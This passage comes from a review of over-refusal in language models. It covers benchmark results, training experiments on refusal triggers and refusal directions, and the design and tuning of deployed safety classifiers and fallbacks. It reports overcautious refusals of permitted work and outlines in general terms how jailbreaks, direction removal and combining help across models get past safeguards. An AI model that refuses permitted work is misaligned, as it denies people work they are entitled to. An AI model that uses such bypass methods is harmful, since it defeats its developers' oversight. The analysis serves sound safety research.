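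Even the four strictest models, which needlessly refused harmless questions, failed seriously on some dangerous ones. One theme from the most dangerous set, left unnamed by Marshall and colleagues, accounted for over 40% of the questions that each of these models answered but should have refused. Most of the 52 models answered every question on that theme.

Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July, weeks after the first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the dangerous and restricted questions, up from 45.5%, while the share of harmless questions it answered changed by at most about two percentage points. This is fairly good evidence that a service can become stricter about dangerous questions with little extra over-refusal. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on dangerous and restricted questions fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, so a published score may be out of date within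 weeks.

A strict model also prevents less harm if people can get the answer elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 questions in the first two sets.

### Partial answers

A model can also give a partial answer that is useful and safe. If someone asks about mixing two dangerous drugs, the model could explain the risk without suggesting doses. Zhang and colleagues measure this as "safe completion", the share of responses that acknowledge the risk and still give substantial, accurate information.

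On the hardest health prompts, Qwen-Max refused 0.1% and gave safe completions to about 70%. Meditron-7B, a specialised medical model, refused only 6.9% but gave safe completions to fewer than 10%. The two models would look fairly similar if only refusals were counted, even though Meditron rarely gave a useful answer.

Partial answers also make the RefusalBench results harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks permissive because it refused only 17% of dual-use prompts, but it answered only 16% in full and gave partial answers to 64%. Weidener and colleagues did not assess whether those partial answers would help someone cause harm. They could contain a full procedure with a warning, or just general background.

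### Who decides what is harmless

RefusalBench and BioSecBench-Refusal score two very similar tasks in opposite ways. Refusing to design a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin raises a model's J in RefusalBench, while BioSecBench-Refusal counts refusing to design proteins that bind to cobra toxin as refusing routine research. Either protein could be the start of an antidote. RefusalBench assigns risk by the target's legal and biological classification, while BioSecBench-Refusal relies on experts and published research.

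The choice of dangerous prompts can change the ranking of models. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that openly ask for help in making something more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of these, and using them as the dangerous set raises its J from 0.13 to 0.92, above Claude Opus 4.5's 0.67. Gemini usually refuses open requests for harm but rarely refuses requests for help with research on dangerous organisms, which may be what its developer intended.

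For some questions, the right response depends on the user. If a virologist and an anonymous member of the public sent the same question from BioTIER's middle set, refusing would be correct only for the member of the public. Wintermute and colleagues say that even their routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", and that developers can reasonably choose different levels of strictness.

AI labels can be less reliable than expert labels. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful health prompts, then kept a rewritten prompt as harmless if at least four of seven AI moderators approved it. One of the prompts they kept asks for a way of "reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story", which seems to mean presenting the colours in skin images so that they support a false account of a mole. Fifteen models refused, and some of those refusals may well have been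 right.

### Grading thousands of answers

Researchers usually use software to identify refusals. The simplest programs look for stock phrases, as in Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* data, and can wrongly count an answer as a refusal when it begins with an apology and then helps. Zhang and colleagues used phrase matching to count refusals and a language model to grade safe completions. By these measures, GPT-5 refused 66.8% of the hardest prompts but also had a high rate of safe completion. If these had all been full refusals, at most a third of its answers could have been safe completions, so phrase matching probably overcounted refusals.

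Language models are better graders, and they agree well on what counts as refusing. Al Hasan and Biswas used two, whose estimates had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 0.11% of toxic prompts according to one grader and 1.12% according to the other. Needless refusals are therefore often easier to measure than the harm that the other refusals prevented.

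Graders can also fail badly. In a follow-up to RefusalBench, one of three graders marked 58% of the answers it graded as non-responsive, although those answers contained long technical explanations. Weidener and colleagues noticed the problem and changed how they counted refusals.

Even a perfect count of refusals would miss some failures. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), a study of political censorship, found models that never refused but gave heavily slanted answers. *IatroBench* (2026) weights missing medical advice by how urgent the case is. It points out that the usual score treats a refusal to tell a joke the same as a refusal to help assess a patient's condition.

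### Test prompts and ordinary requests

Most of these prompts are near the boundary between harmless and dangerous, where errors are most likely. Zhang and colleagues went further and put a prompt in their hardest set only if at least 10 of the 30 models they tested had refused it. The 30 models' average refusal rate on that set therefore had to be at least a third, however well they handled other prompts.

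Refusal rates on more ordinary text can be much lower. Airavata refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts but only 0.6% of prompts from BOLD, a collection based on Wikipedia text about people from different groups. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the harmless protein-design tasks in RefusalBench but 21.3% of the harmless questions in BioTIER, which tend to be shorter and more conceptual. Neither figure measures how often it would refuse biologists' questions in practice, because estimating that would require a sample of their real questions.

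The instructions that a company gives its model also affect how often it refuses requests. Weidener and colleagues tested four alternative sets of instructions on five models. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models but by 27 to 87 points for the other three, mainly because one set included an instruction to refuse when in doubt.

Tests made of single questions can also understate the problem for agents, because one refusal may stop a long task. An agent with an independent 3% chance of refusing at each of 20 harmless steps would fail to finish 46% of the time. Refusals within one task are probably not independent, since the same subject comes up at every step, so researchers need to test whole tasks to find the real figure.

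## Experiments: why refusal training overshoots and what narrows it

Many of the harmless prompts that models refused in the previous section resembled dangerous ones. Developers usually teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Here, each example pairs a harmful request with a refusal. Over-refusal can then arise in three steps:

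1. The model sees many harmful requests, each followed by a refusal.
2. It learns to associate refusal with features of those requests. Some of these are signs of harm, such as an intention to steal. Others are innocent, such as the subject, a word like "kill" or the phrase "can you help me".
3. It later refuses a harmless request that shares some of the innocent features.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives two examples of over-refusal by a model called SafeLM. The model refused to design an advertisement for diapers because it would not help with children's products. It also refused to use a Shakespearean style for a trip to Japan, which it called inappropriate.

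### Refusal triggers

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested this explanation by removing only the harm from harmful training prompts. They call what remains a refusal trigger. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one and retrieve documents legally. Xue and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o for the rewriting and kept only triggers that it did not refuse to answer. GPT-4o then reworded each trigger at three levels, each further from the original. At the third level, the example asked only how to obtain documents safely from an office.

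They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that started out refusing very little. The table shows how often it refused these harmless prompts:

| Prompt | Before fine-tuning | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

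The model refused less often as the wording moved away from the training prompts. The rewording also made the prompts vaguer, so similarity may not fully explain the drop. But the model had answered nearly all of them before fine-tuning, so the training caused the refusals.

Xue and colleagues also compared activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a prompt. The ordinary user questions that a fine-tuned Llama 2 refused had activations closer to those of the triggers than the questions it answered did.

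*BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) provides weaker evidence of the same kind for biology. Internal features associated with refusal were active on 82 of 100 harmless biology prompts, even though the model answered them. The features may respond to biology in general, but this was a weekend project on small models, and DeLeeuw had not validated what the features represent.

### How training on one prompt affects another

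Each training step adjusts a network's weights to make the desired answer more likely. If two prompts call for similar adjustments, teaching the model to refuse one also makes it more likely to refuse the other. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, express this as a rough rule. After a training step that teaches the model to refuse prompt A,

change in the chance of refusing prompt B ≈ a constant × K(A, B),

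where K measures how similar the adjustments for the two prompts are.

They estimated K for 25 toxic prompts, 25 harmless prompts that look toxic and 25 ordinary prompts. K was high between the toxic prompts and their harmless look-alikes, and stayed high throughout refusal training. One such pair was a harmless question about how to eliminate jobs at a company and a toxic one about how to "terminate" people the user disliked. Some refusal also spread to ordinary questions. In a small Qwen model, the chance of refusing a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% during training.

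An obvious remedy is to include look-alikes with helpful answers in the training data. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, investigated why models still refuse look-alikes after such training. They found two possible causes in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers:

- Harmful prompts and look-alikes formed visibly separate groups at layer 13 but overlapped more and more in later layers. This evidence comes from flat plots of activations with thousands of dimensions, so the groups may still be separable in ways the plots don't show.
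- The adjustments from harmful prompts resembled one another, so they added up. Their combined effect was closer to the adjustment that would teach the model to refuse a look-alike than to the one that would teach it to answer. Refusals are repetitive, while helpful answers differ from question to question.

### One refusal direction or several

Researchers can treat a network's activations at one layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They find a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average point for harmless prompts from the average point for prompts that call for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that a single direction largely controls refusal. Removing it made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

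If a single direction controls refusal, adjusting it would raise or lower needless and warranted refusals together. With several directions, a developer might be able to weaken the one that causes needless refusals without changing the others.

Joad and colleagues calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and needless refusals of harmless prompts. Most pairs had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, but adding any of them had nearly the same effect. The researchers used 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the model initially refused half of each. In a Gemma model, every direction pushed the refusal rate above 90% for both harmful and harmless prompts. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model raised a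 moral objection or said that it wasn't human.

These figures come from strong interventions, and any two directions would look alike once the model refused nearly everything. But Joad and colleagues report that the two rates also rose together as they increased the intervention's strength from a low level.

Removing the general safety direction ended refusal on only 2% to 14% of the harmful prompts that three models had previously refused. Removing a direction calculated from all 11 kinds ended it on 70% to 87%. Refusal therefore seems to have several components with a shared core, even though adding any one of the directions changes it in much the same way.

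Lu and colleagues had mixed results with a more selective method called Surgical, which adds a direction for toxic prompts and removes one for harmless prompts that resemble them. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts answered rose from 34% to 71%, while safety fell from 95% to 93%. But an AI judge preferred the resulting answers to the ordinary model's only 36% of the time. With the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 72% to 54%.

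### Harmless examples that match the triggers

To narrow the gap, a remedy has to reduce needless refusals without increasing harmful answers. Making a model refuse less of everything also reduces over-refusal, but it only moves the threshold.

Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general harmless training examples with just 248 that they had made from the triggers. These are the results for Llama 3:

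| Fine-tuning | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | School mathematics problems refused | Harmful SorryBench prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 0% | 85.7% |
| Refusals and general examples | 99.9% | 95.8% | 1.4% |
| Refusals and matched examples | 59.2% | 1.0% | 8.0% |

The matched examples greatly reduced needless refusals, but the model also answered almost six times as many harmful prompts. The baseline was also very poor, since nobody would release a chatbot that refused 96% of school mathematics problems.

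When Xue and colleagues made the harmless examples less similar to the triggers, harmful answers fell from 8% to about 4%, but refusals of ordinary user questions rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%. Much of the benefit therefore came from changing the threshold for refusal, although the drop in refused mathematics problems looks like a real improvement in telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

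Chen, Hao and colleagues got a better result from plain fine-tuning on 500 examples, 100 of which paired harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones with helpful answers. After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 66% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, up from 26%. Its safety score stayed at 96% on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, and fell from 99.8% to 97.9% on another set.

### Separating look-alikes from harmful prompts

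Lu and colleagues added a stage before refusal training that pushes the activations for 250 harmless XSTest prompts away from those for 500 toxic prompts, so that later training on toxic prompts affects harmless ones less. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of OR-Bench prompts answered from 34% to 71%, while safety fell from 95% to 94%. Adding the XSTest prompts to the ordinary training data instead reached only 53%. However, the AI judge preferred the answers produced with the extra stage only 46% of the time.

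The method performed worse when Chen, Hao and colleagues tried it on three other models. It beat plain fine-tuning on the hard OR-Bench prompts by only 3 to 7 percentage points, and safety on JailbreakBench fell by 2 to 7 points. They were comparing it with their own method, but their results suggest that its benefits depend on the model and training data.

Their own method changes the training steps for look-alikes by finding the ten main directions in which harmful prompts adjust the weights and removing the components along those directions from the look-alikes' adjustments. It also pushes the activations for the two kinds of prompt apart. The three models answered 11 to 14 percentage points more of the hard OR-Bench prompts than they did with plain fine-tuning, and their JailbreakBench scores stayed the same or rose by one point. This is some of the clearest evidence that the gap can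 be narrowed without making models less safe. But the models are old, and a set of about 100 harmful requests could easily miss a small increase in harmful answers.

### Changing the wording of refusals

Refusal examples usually begin with a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) varied this wording while keeping the same 256 harmful prompts. After training on the usual wording, Llama-3.1-8B declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. After training on the reasons alone, it explained how, but still refused to help blow up a house.

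| Refusal examples | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful AdvBench prompts answered | Harmful MaliciousInstruct prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Reason, then stock sentence | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason that names the specific request | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Any fixed opening seems to cause much of the problem. When every reason began with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44% of the harmless prompts. Using 15 different refusal sentences raised the figure to 55%. The model may learn to associate a stock sentence with individual words more easily than a reason, which has to fit the request.

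Kim and Kim tested this by using the stock sentence only in examples that contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions answered fell from 88% to 72%. With any of four other words, the share stayed at 88% to 90%.

Removing the stock sentence narrowed the gap and left safety nearly unchanged. On four test sets that include attempts to trick the model, harmful answers averaged 20% with reasons only and 21% with the usual wording. The increase on MaliciousInstruct may mean that some protection is lost, and Mistral-7B showed a similar increase, from 0% to 6%.

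### Reasoning about context

Some requests have both a harmless and a harmful reading. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models to consider both readings. One AI agent wrote prompts that seemed harmful but weren't, while another judged whether they were unsafe. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one of a group of models refused it. The training answers separate the two readings, respond fully to the harmless one and explain the concern about the other.

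Adding 1,300 of these examples to 12,000 general ones raised Llama-3-8B's score on hard OR-Bench prompts from 44.6% to 64.7%, and its score on harmful SorryBench prompts from 94.7% to 95.6%. The apparent narrowing of the gap may partly reflect the scoring, which counts a safe partial answer as a success on both harmful and harmless prompts. A model that gave a cautious partial answer to every prompt would score 100% on both without distinguishing between them. The versions trained to reason at length scored almost 100% on OR-Bench and about 97% on SorryBench, so it would be useful to know how many of their answers were partial.

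Training models to reason about safety can also make over-refusal much worse. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that write out their reasoning before answering. R2D, an existing method for this kind of training, raised their refusal rates on ordinary harmless requests from 4–17% to 37–72%.

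Their alternative, PreSafe, trains a model to decide, before it starts reasoning, whether to refuse. A small classifier first learns which requests a safer model refuses. The reasoning model then learns to encode the same decision in its activations. With PreSafe, the six models refused 93% to 97% of harmful requests and 7% to 14% of harmless ones. The two Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. In the smaller one, refusals rose from 74% to 97% on harmful requests and fell from 17% to 10% on harmless ones. The other four models became much safer but also refused more harmless requests. The harmless requests were ordinary instructions, so the test doesn't show how PreSafe handles harmless requests that look harmful.

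### Safe-completion training

OpenAI changed its approach more fundamentally with GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that OpenAI had previously trained ChatGPT's models to either comply fully or refuse, depending on the user's intent. This works well for openly malicious requests but poorly when the intent is unclear. It is especially unsuited to biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one could help an attacker.

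OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone asking for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person might be preparing for a holiday, doing a school project or building explosives. A model trained to comply or refuse has to guess which. Safe-completion training instead judges the answer, and rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the company's safety policy. Suppose that graders scored three possible answers like this:

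| Answer | Helpfulness out of 10 | Allowed by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact figures and a design for an igniter | 10 | No |
| General explanation and advice on using commercial igniters safely | 6 | Yes |
| Refusal | 1 | Yes |

The second answer is the best one allowed, whoever is asking. The model no longer needs to identify the bomb-maker, because it withholds the dangerous details from everyone. OpenAI replaced a proxy based on the request with one based on the output. The new proxy is closer to the intended property, since "gives no real help to a weapons maker" concerns what the model provides.

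OpenAI compared GPT-5's reasoning model with o3, an earlier model that had refusal training. It also ran controlled experiments, which are important because the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI reports that in both comparisons, safe-completion training improved safety, especially on dual-use prompts, made the remaining failures less severe, and made the models substantially more helpful. Improving both safety and helpfulness narrows the gap, although OpenAI was testing its own method.

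Some over-caution remains and is harder to count. A professional who needs the exact ignition energy gets a polite but incomplete answer, and a test that counts only refusals would record this as a success. The policy may also forbid harmless details.

Later evidence suggests that models don't always learn to give such answers. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models that accept both images and text. The GPT-5 family had the highest average rate of safe completion, at only 7.9%. GPT-5-Nano did best at 12.9% but was the least consistent when the researchers slightly altered the inputs. The larger models mostly complied or refused outright. Qwen-Max did far better than this in the health test from the previous section, so the rate depends heavily on the prompts and on what counts as safe completion.

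*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, which adds explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals without changing which requests the model refuses. This could make a refusal less of a setback for the user.

None of these methods helps if a separate filter blocks the request first, as GPT-5.5's filter did with many of the routine biology tasks described in the previous section.

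## Deployed systems: safety classifiers set to block harmless requests

A filter can be much stricter than the model behind it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, with its filters off, the model refused none of the harmless prompts in a standard test covering 16 sensitive subjects in seven languages. With the filters on, Anthropic sends a large share of questions about virology, toxicology and drug design to a less capable model.

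### Written rules and generated examples

Anthropic's current filters build on a method that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described in *Constitutional Classifiers*:

1. The developer writes a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. Recipes for mustard are fine, for example, but recipes for mustard gas are not.
2. A language model uses the rules to generate many examples of both kinds, including translations and the sort of rewording that attackers use.
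3. The developer trains one classifier on requests and another on answers, so the system can also stop an answer partway through.

An early version of the classifiers withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to defeat it, but it refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. A later version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%. It probably added so few refusals because the rules covered a narrow range of weapons questions.

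By September 2026, Anthropic's cybersecurity filter worked in two stages. A small program called a probe read the model's internal activations during every conversation and flagged conversations related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examined the flagged conversations, and the system combined the two results to decide whether to block.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the system blocks only requests that both stages flag. If the probe flags 4% of harmless requests and the second stage flags a tenth of those, the system blocks 0.4% of harmless requests, and the second stage, which takes more compute, runs on only about 4% of the traffic. But a harmful request gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage catches 99% of the harmful requests it receives, the two together catch about 98%.

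### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Vetted organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

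Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said it no longer trusted such a narrow filter because well-resourced groups might seek help with very risky research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. It outperformed specialised protein models without being trained specifically for the task. The virus is commonly used to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

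Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, along with a broad range of cybersecurity requests. It called the safeguards stricter than ideal and said it had chosen them to release the model quickly. Requests fell back to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions.

### What a fallback costs

A false positive does less harm if it leads to a fallback instead of a refusal, because the user still gets an answer. But the answer comes from a weaker model, and how much weaker depends on the task. Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of 66 difficult programming and engineering tasks. Mythos 5.1 completed 60.9% of them, and Opus 5, which now answers blocked biology requests, completed 52.3%. On a companion set of 70 tasks from scientific research, Fable 5.1 completed 52.6% and Opus 5 completed 29.0%. A fallback to Opus 5 would therefore lower the success rate by about a seventh on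 tasks like the first set and by almost half on tasks like the second.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that after a fallback, the conversation stays with the older model unless the user switches back. Even then, the classifier may flag the conversation again because the original request is still in it. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a user can lose access to the newer model because of text that someone else wrote. Programmers who build their own software on the model get no fallback unless they set one up.

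When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with fallbacks switched on, several measures of alignment became slightly worse because the older models that took over were less well aligned. Those models were also less able to help someone do serious damage.

### Four categories of cyber use

In July Anthropic published the rules for its cybersecurity classifiers, which divide requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
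|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power grid | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, teaching | Allow, though some blocks will occur |

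The third row is where most of the safety margin lies, though some benign requests fall into it too.

A company might hire security experts to attack its own systems and report the weaknesses. Their requests belong to the second category, and a classifier that blocks them is working as Anthropic intended. The experts' work still meets the original requirement of not helping criminals, so these requests are part of the gap. Anthropic counts a blocked request as a false positive only if the classifier was not meant to block it, so a perfect classifier would have no false positives and would still block all of these requests.

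The gap therefore comes partly from rules that forbid some legitimate work and partly from a classifier that applies those rules too broadly. A more accurate classifier can reduce only the second part. To reduce the first, Anthropic has to change the rules or find out who is asking, as its trusted-access programmes try to do.

### How a wide margin limits tricks

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past the safeguards. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, a request for a working cyberattack scores 90, and a jailbreak lowers any score by 30 points. The reworded request scores 60, so a classifier that blocks everything above 70 would let it through, but one that blocks everything above 40 would still stop it. With the lower cut-off, the jailbreak works only for requests that originally scored 70 or less, which are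 much less likely to be dangerous.

With this margin, the classifier also blocks every request that scores between 40 and 70 from users who try no tricks. The margin fails against a trick that lowers scores by 60 points. Anthropic considers weaker tricks much more common and says that the jailbreaks reported by the end of June had reached only into the margin. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

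### A stricter filter in July

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The suspension was a sound proxy for the order because it kept out all foreign nationals, but it also shut out every American user.

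The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The technique had led Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested less capable models and reported that several could find the same flaws and all could produce the same demonstration. By this account, the new classifier mostly blocked help that Fable 5's users could already get from weaker models, while interrupting ordinary programming more often. But the account is Anthropic's own, and closing a known bypass may also prevent someone from developing it into something more dangerous.

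### Rewriting the biology rules in August

The 85% drop in biology fallbacks in August followed several weeks of work on the classifier's constitution. Anthropic described the harmless uses in much more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, generated new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier.

Most of the benefit went to people with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and to students and clinicians. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. An average may not show this difference. For example, if 90 of every 100 fallbacks had come from everyday questions and 10 from research, Anthropic could have removed 85 without unblocking any researchers.

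The fall could have come from a more accurate classifier, a higher cut-off, or both. A higher cut-off would also let through more of the dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier had become better at subtle distinctions and would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed without knowing what share of dangerous requests the classifier missed before and after the fall.

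### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Kelly reports in *Claude Fable 5.1* that its cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

A change in the rules probably caused part of this fall. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which users usually receive. Defenders normally have the source code of their own software and attackers often don't, so Anthropic treats the form of the code as a sign of the user's purpose. This sign is easy to check but imperfect, because a defender may need to examine a program bought from someone else, and an attacker can read the source code of any open-source project.

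The classifiers also blocked less of the work that the rules had always allowed. Anthropic took a sample of real cybersecurity conversations with two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's did, but more than those of Opus 5 or the smaller Sonnet 5. The share blocked is close to a true false-positive rate, because every conversation picked out was supposed to be harmless. But the language model applied Anthropic's policy, so its selection would leave out legitimate work that the policy forbids.

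Sonnet 5's safeguards blocked less defensive coding than Fable 5.1's, but they also missed some searches for flaws in compiled programs. Because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks, Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin even while trying to reduce false positives. As models become more capable, a developer may have to keep improving its classifiers just to stop over-blocking from rising.

The current version, Fable 5.2, came out in November. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If nearly all blocks concerned these two subjects, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been for cybersecurity. Out of every 100 blocks, roughly 75 cybersecurity blocks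 would fall to 30 and 25 biology blocks to 15, leaving 45.

Two successive 60% reductions would leave 16% of the original cybersecurity blocks. This is only a rough estimate of the change since Fable 5, because the first reduction covers Claude Code alone and the second covers three products.

Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit development and most biology research tasks. Blocked cybersecurity requests fall back to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. The Opus models have their own filters, which Anthropic is refining partly by considering signs that a user's account is trustworthy.

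### Measuring the loss of capability

Counts of blocked requests don't show how much work users lose. Two benchmark comparisons come closer, but they measure different things.

AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that Fable 5's overall score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test run by the company Mercor, fell by about 10 points after the service returned in July with stricter safeguards. The drop was largest on observability tasks, which involve finding the cause of a failure from logs and other records. Results on integration tasks, which involve connecting several services, appeared more stable.

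Anthropic's published rules list debugging, log analysis and incident response as benign, so blocks on such tasks are false positives by the company's own definition. The pattern also fits Anthropic's warning that the new classifier would interrupt debugging. But the comparison may also reflect other changes to the service or the testing between June and July. It also measures only what the July change added, because Fable 5 already had a wide safety margin in June.

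The other comparison holds the model fixed. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, and Anthropic ran both on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with the same software and the same level of effort:

| | Score | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 (more permissive safeguards) | 60.9% | 660 |
| Fable 5.1 (general release) | 55.8% | 990 |

The only intended difference between the models is that Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards, so the 5.1-point gap estimates the safeguards' effect on these tasks. The gap equals losing three to four of the 66 tasks completely. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 25. The same comparison for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave 42% and 45%, a smaller gap in the same direction.

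Some of the tasks involve computational biology, which the classifiers are likely to flag, so the average user would probably lose less than this and a biologist would probably lose much more. The result also leaves out any harm from safeguards that both versions share.

### Why a session rate is not a false-positive rate

Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% is the share of sessions with at least one fallback. It is not a false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks, because it includes justified blocks as well as mistaken ones and depends on how long sessions last.

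Suppose the classifier has an independent 0.26% chance of flagging each request. About 5% of sessions with 20 requests would then contain a fallback, compared with about 40% of sessions with 200 requests. A programmer whose agent works for hours would be much more likely to encounter a fallback during a session than someone who asks a few questions, even with the same classifier and equally harmless work. If every session had only one request, fallbacks in 5% of sessions would mean that the classifier flagged 5% of requests.

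The rate also depends on what people ask. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine biology tasks in tests by Wintermute and colleagues, but most Fable 5 sessions presumably weren't about biology, so GPT-5.5's filter isn't necessarily eight times as strict as Fable 5's. The session rate can also fall without any improvement in the filter if biologists learn that Fable 5 won't answer and take their work elsewhere.

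### What is known about misses

Anthropic has published more about the harmful requests that its classifiers miss in cybersecurity than in biology. Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially all of a set of harmful examples from every category the model is meant to block. This result does not establish how the classifiers handle new or disguised requests, because a developer can only include examples it has thought of.

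Gray Swan, an outside company, used an automated attacker to seek help with 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Outside testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 without getting a working attack from it alone. In four sessions, they got one by combining help the rules allow with the work of a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well on their own.

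As those sessions show, any filter that judges requests one at a time can allow pieces of help that break the rules only when combined. A filter strict enough to prevent this would also have to block ordinary bug fixes and explanations.

Anthropic's claims about other updates are less specific. The announcement of the August biology change gives no miss rate. Pogorelec reports, without a figure, Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before. The 99% detection rate from July covers only one technique, which Anthropic already knew about when it trained the classifier.

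### Flagging without blocking

Developers can also look for misuse after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, Claude follows a short instruction to judge whether the conversation might be harmful and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computing because the model has already processed the conversation.

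On Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These detection rates measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so a harmful conversation that neither flags doesn't count as a miss.

A false-positive rate of 1% means 10,000 mistaken flags in a million harmless conversations. If each flag blocked an answer, the mistakes would interrupt 10,000 people's work. Here they instead take up reviewers' time and somewhat reduce privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to investigate attacks and partly to find false positives.

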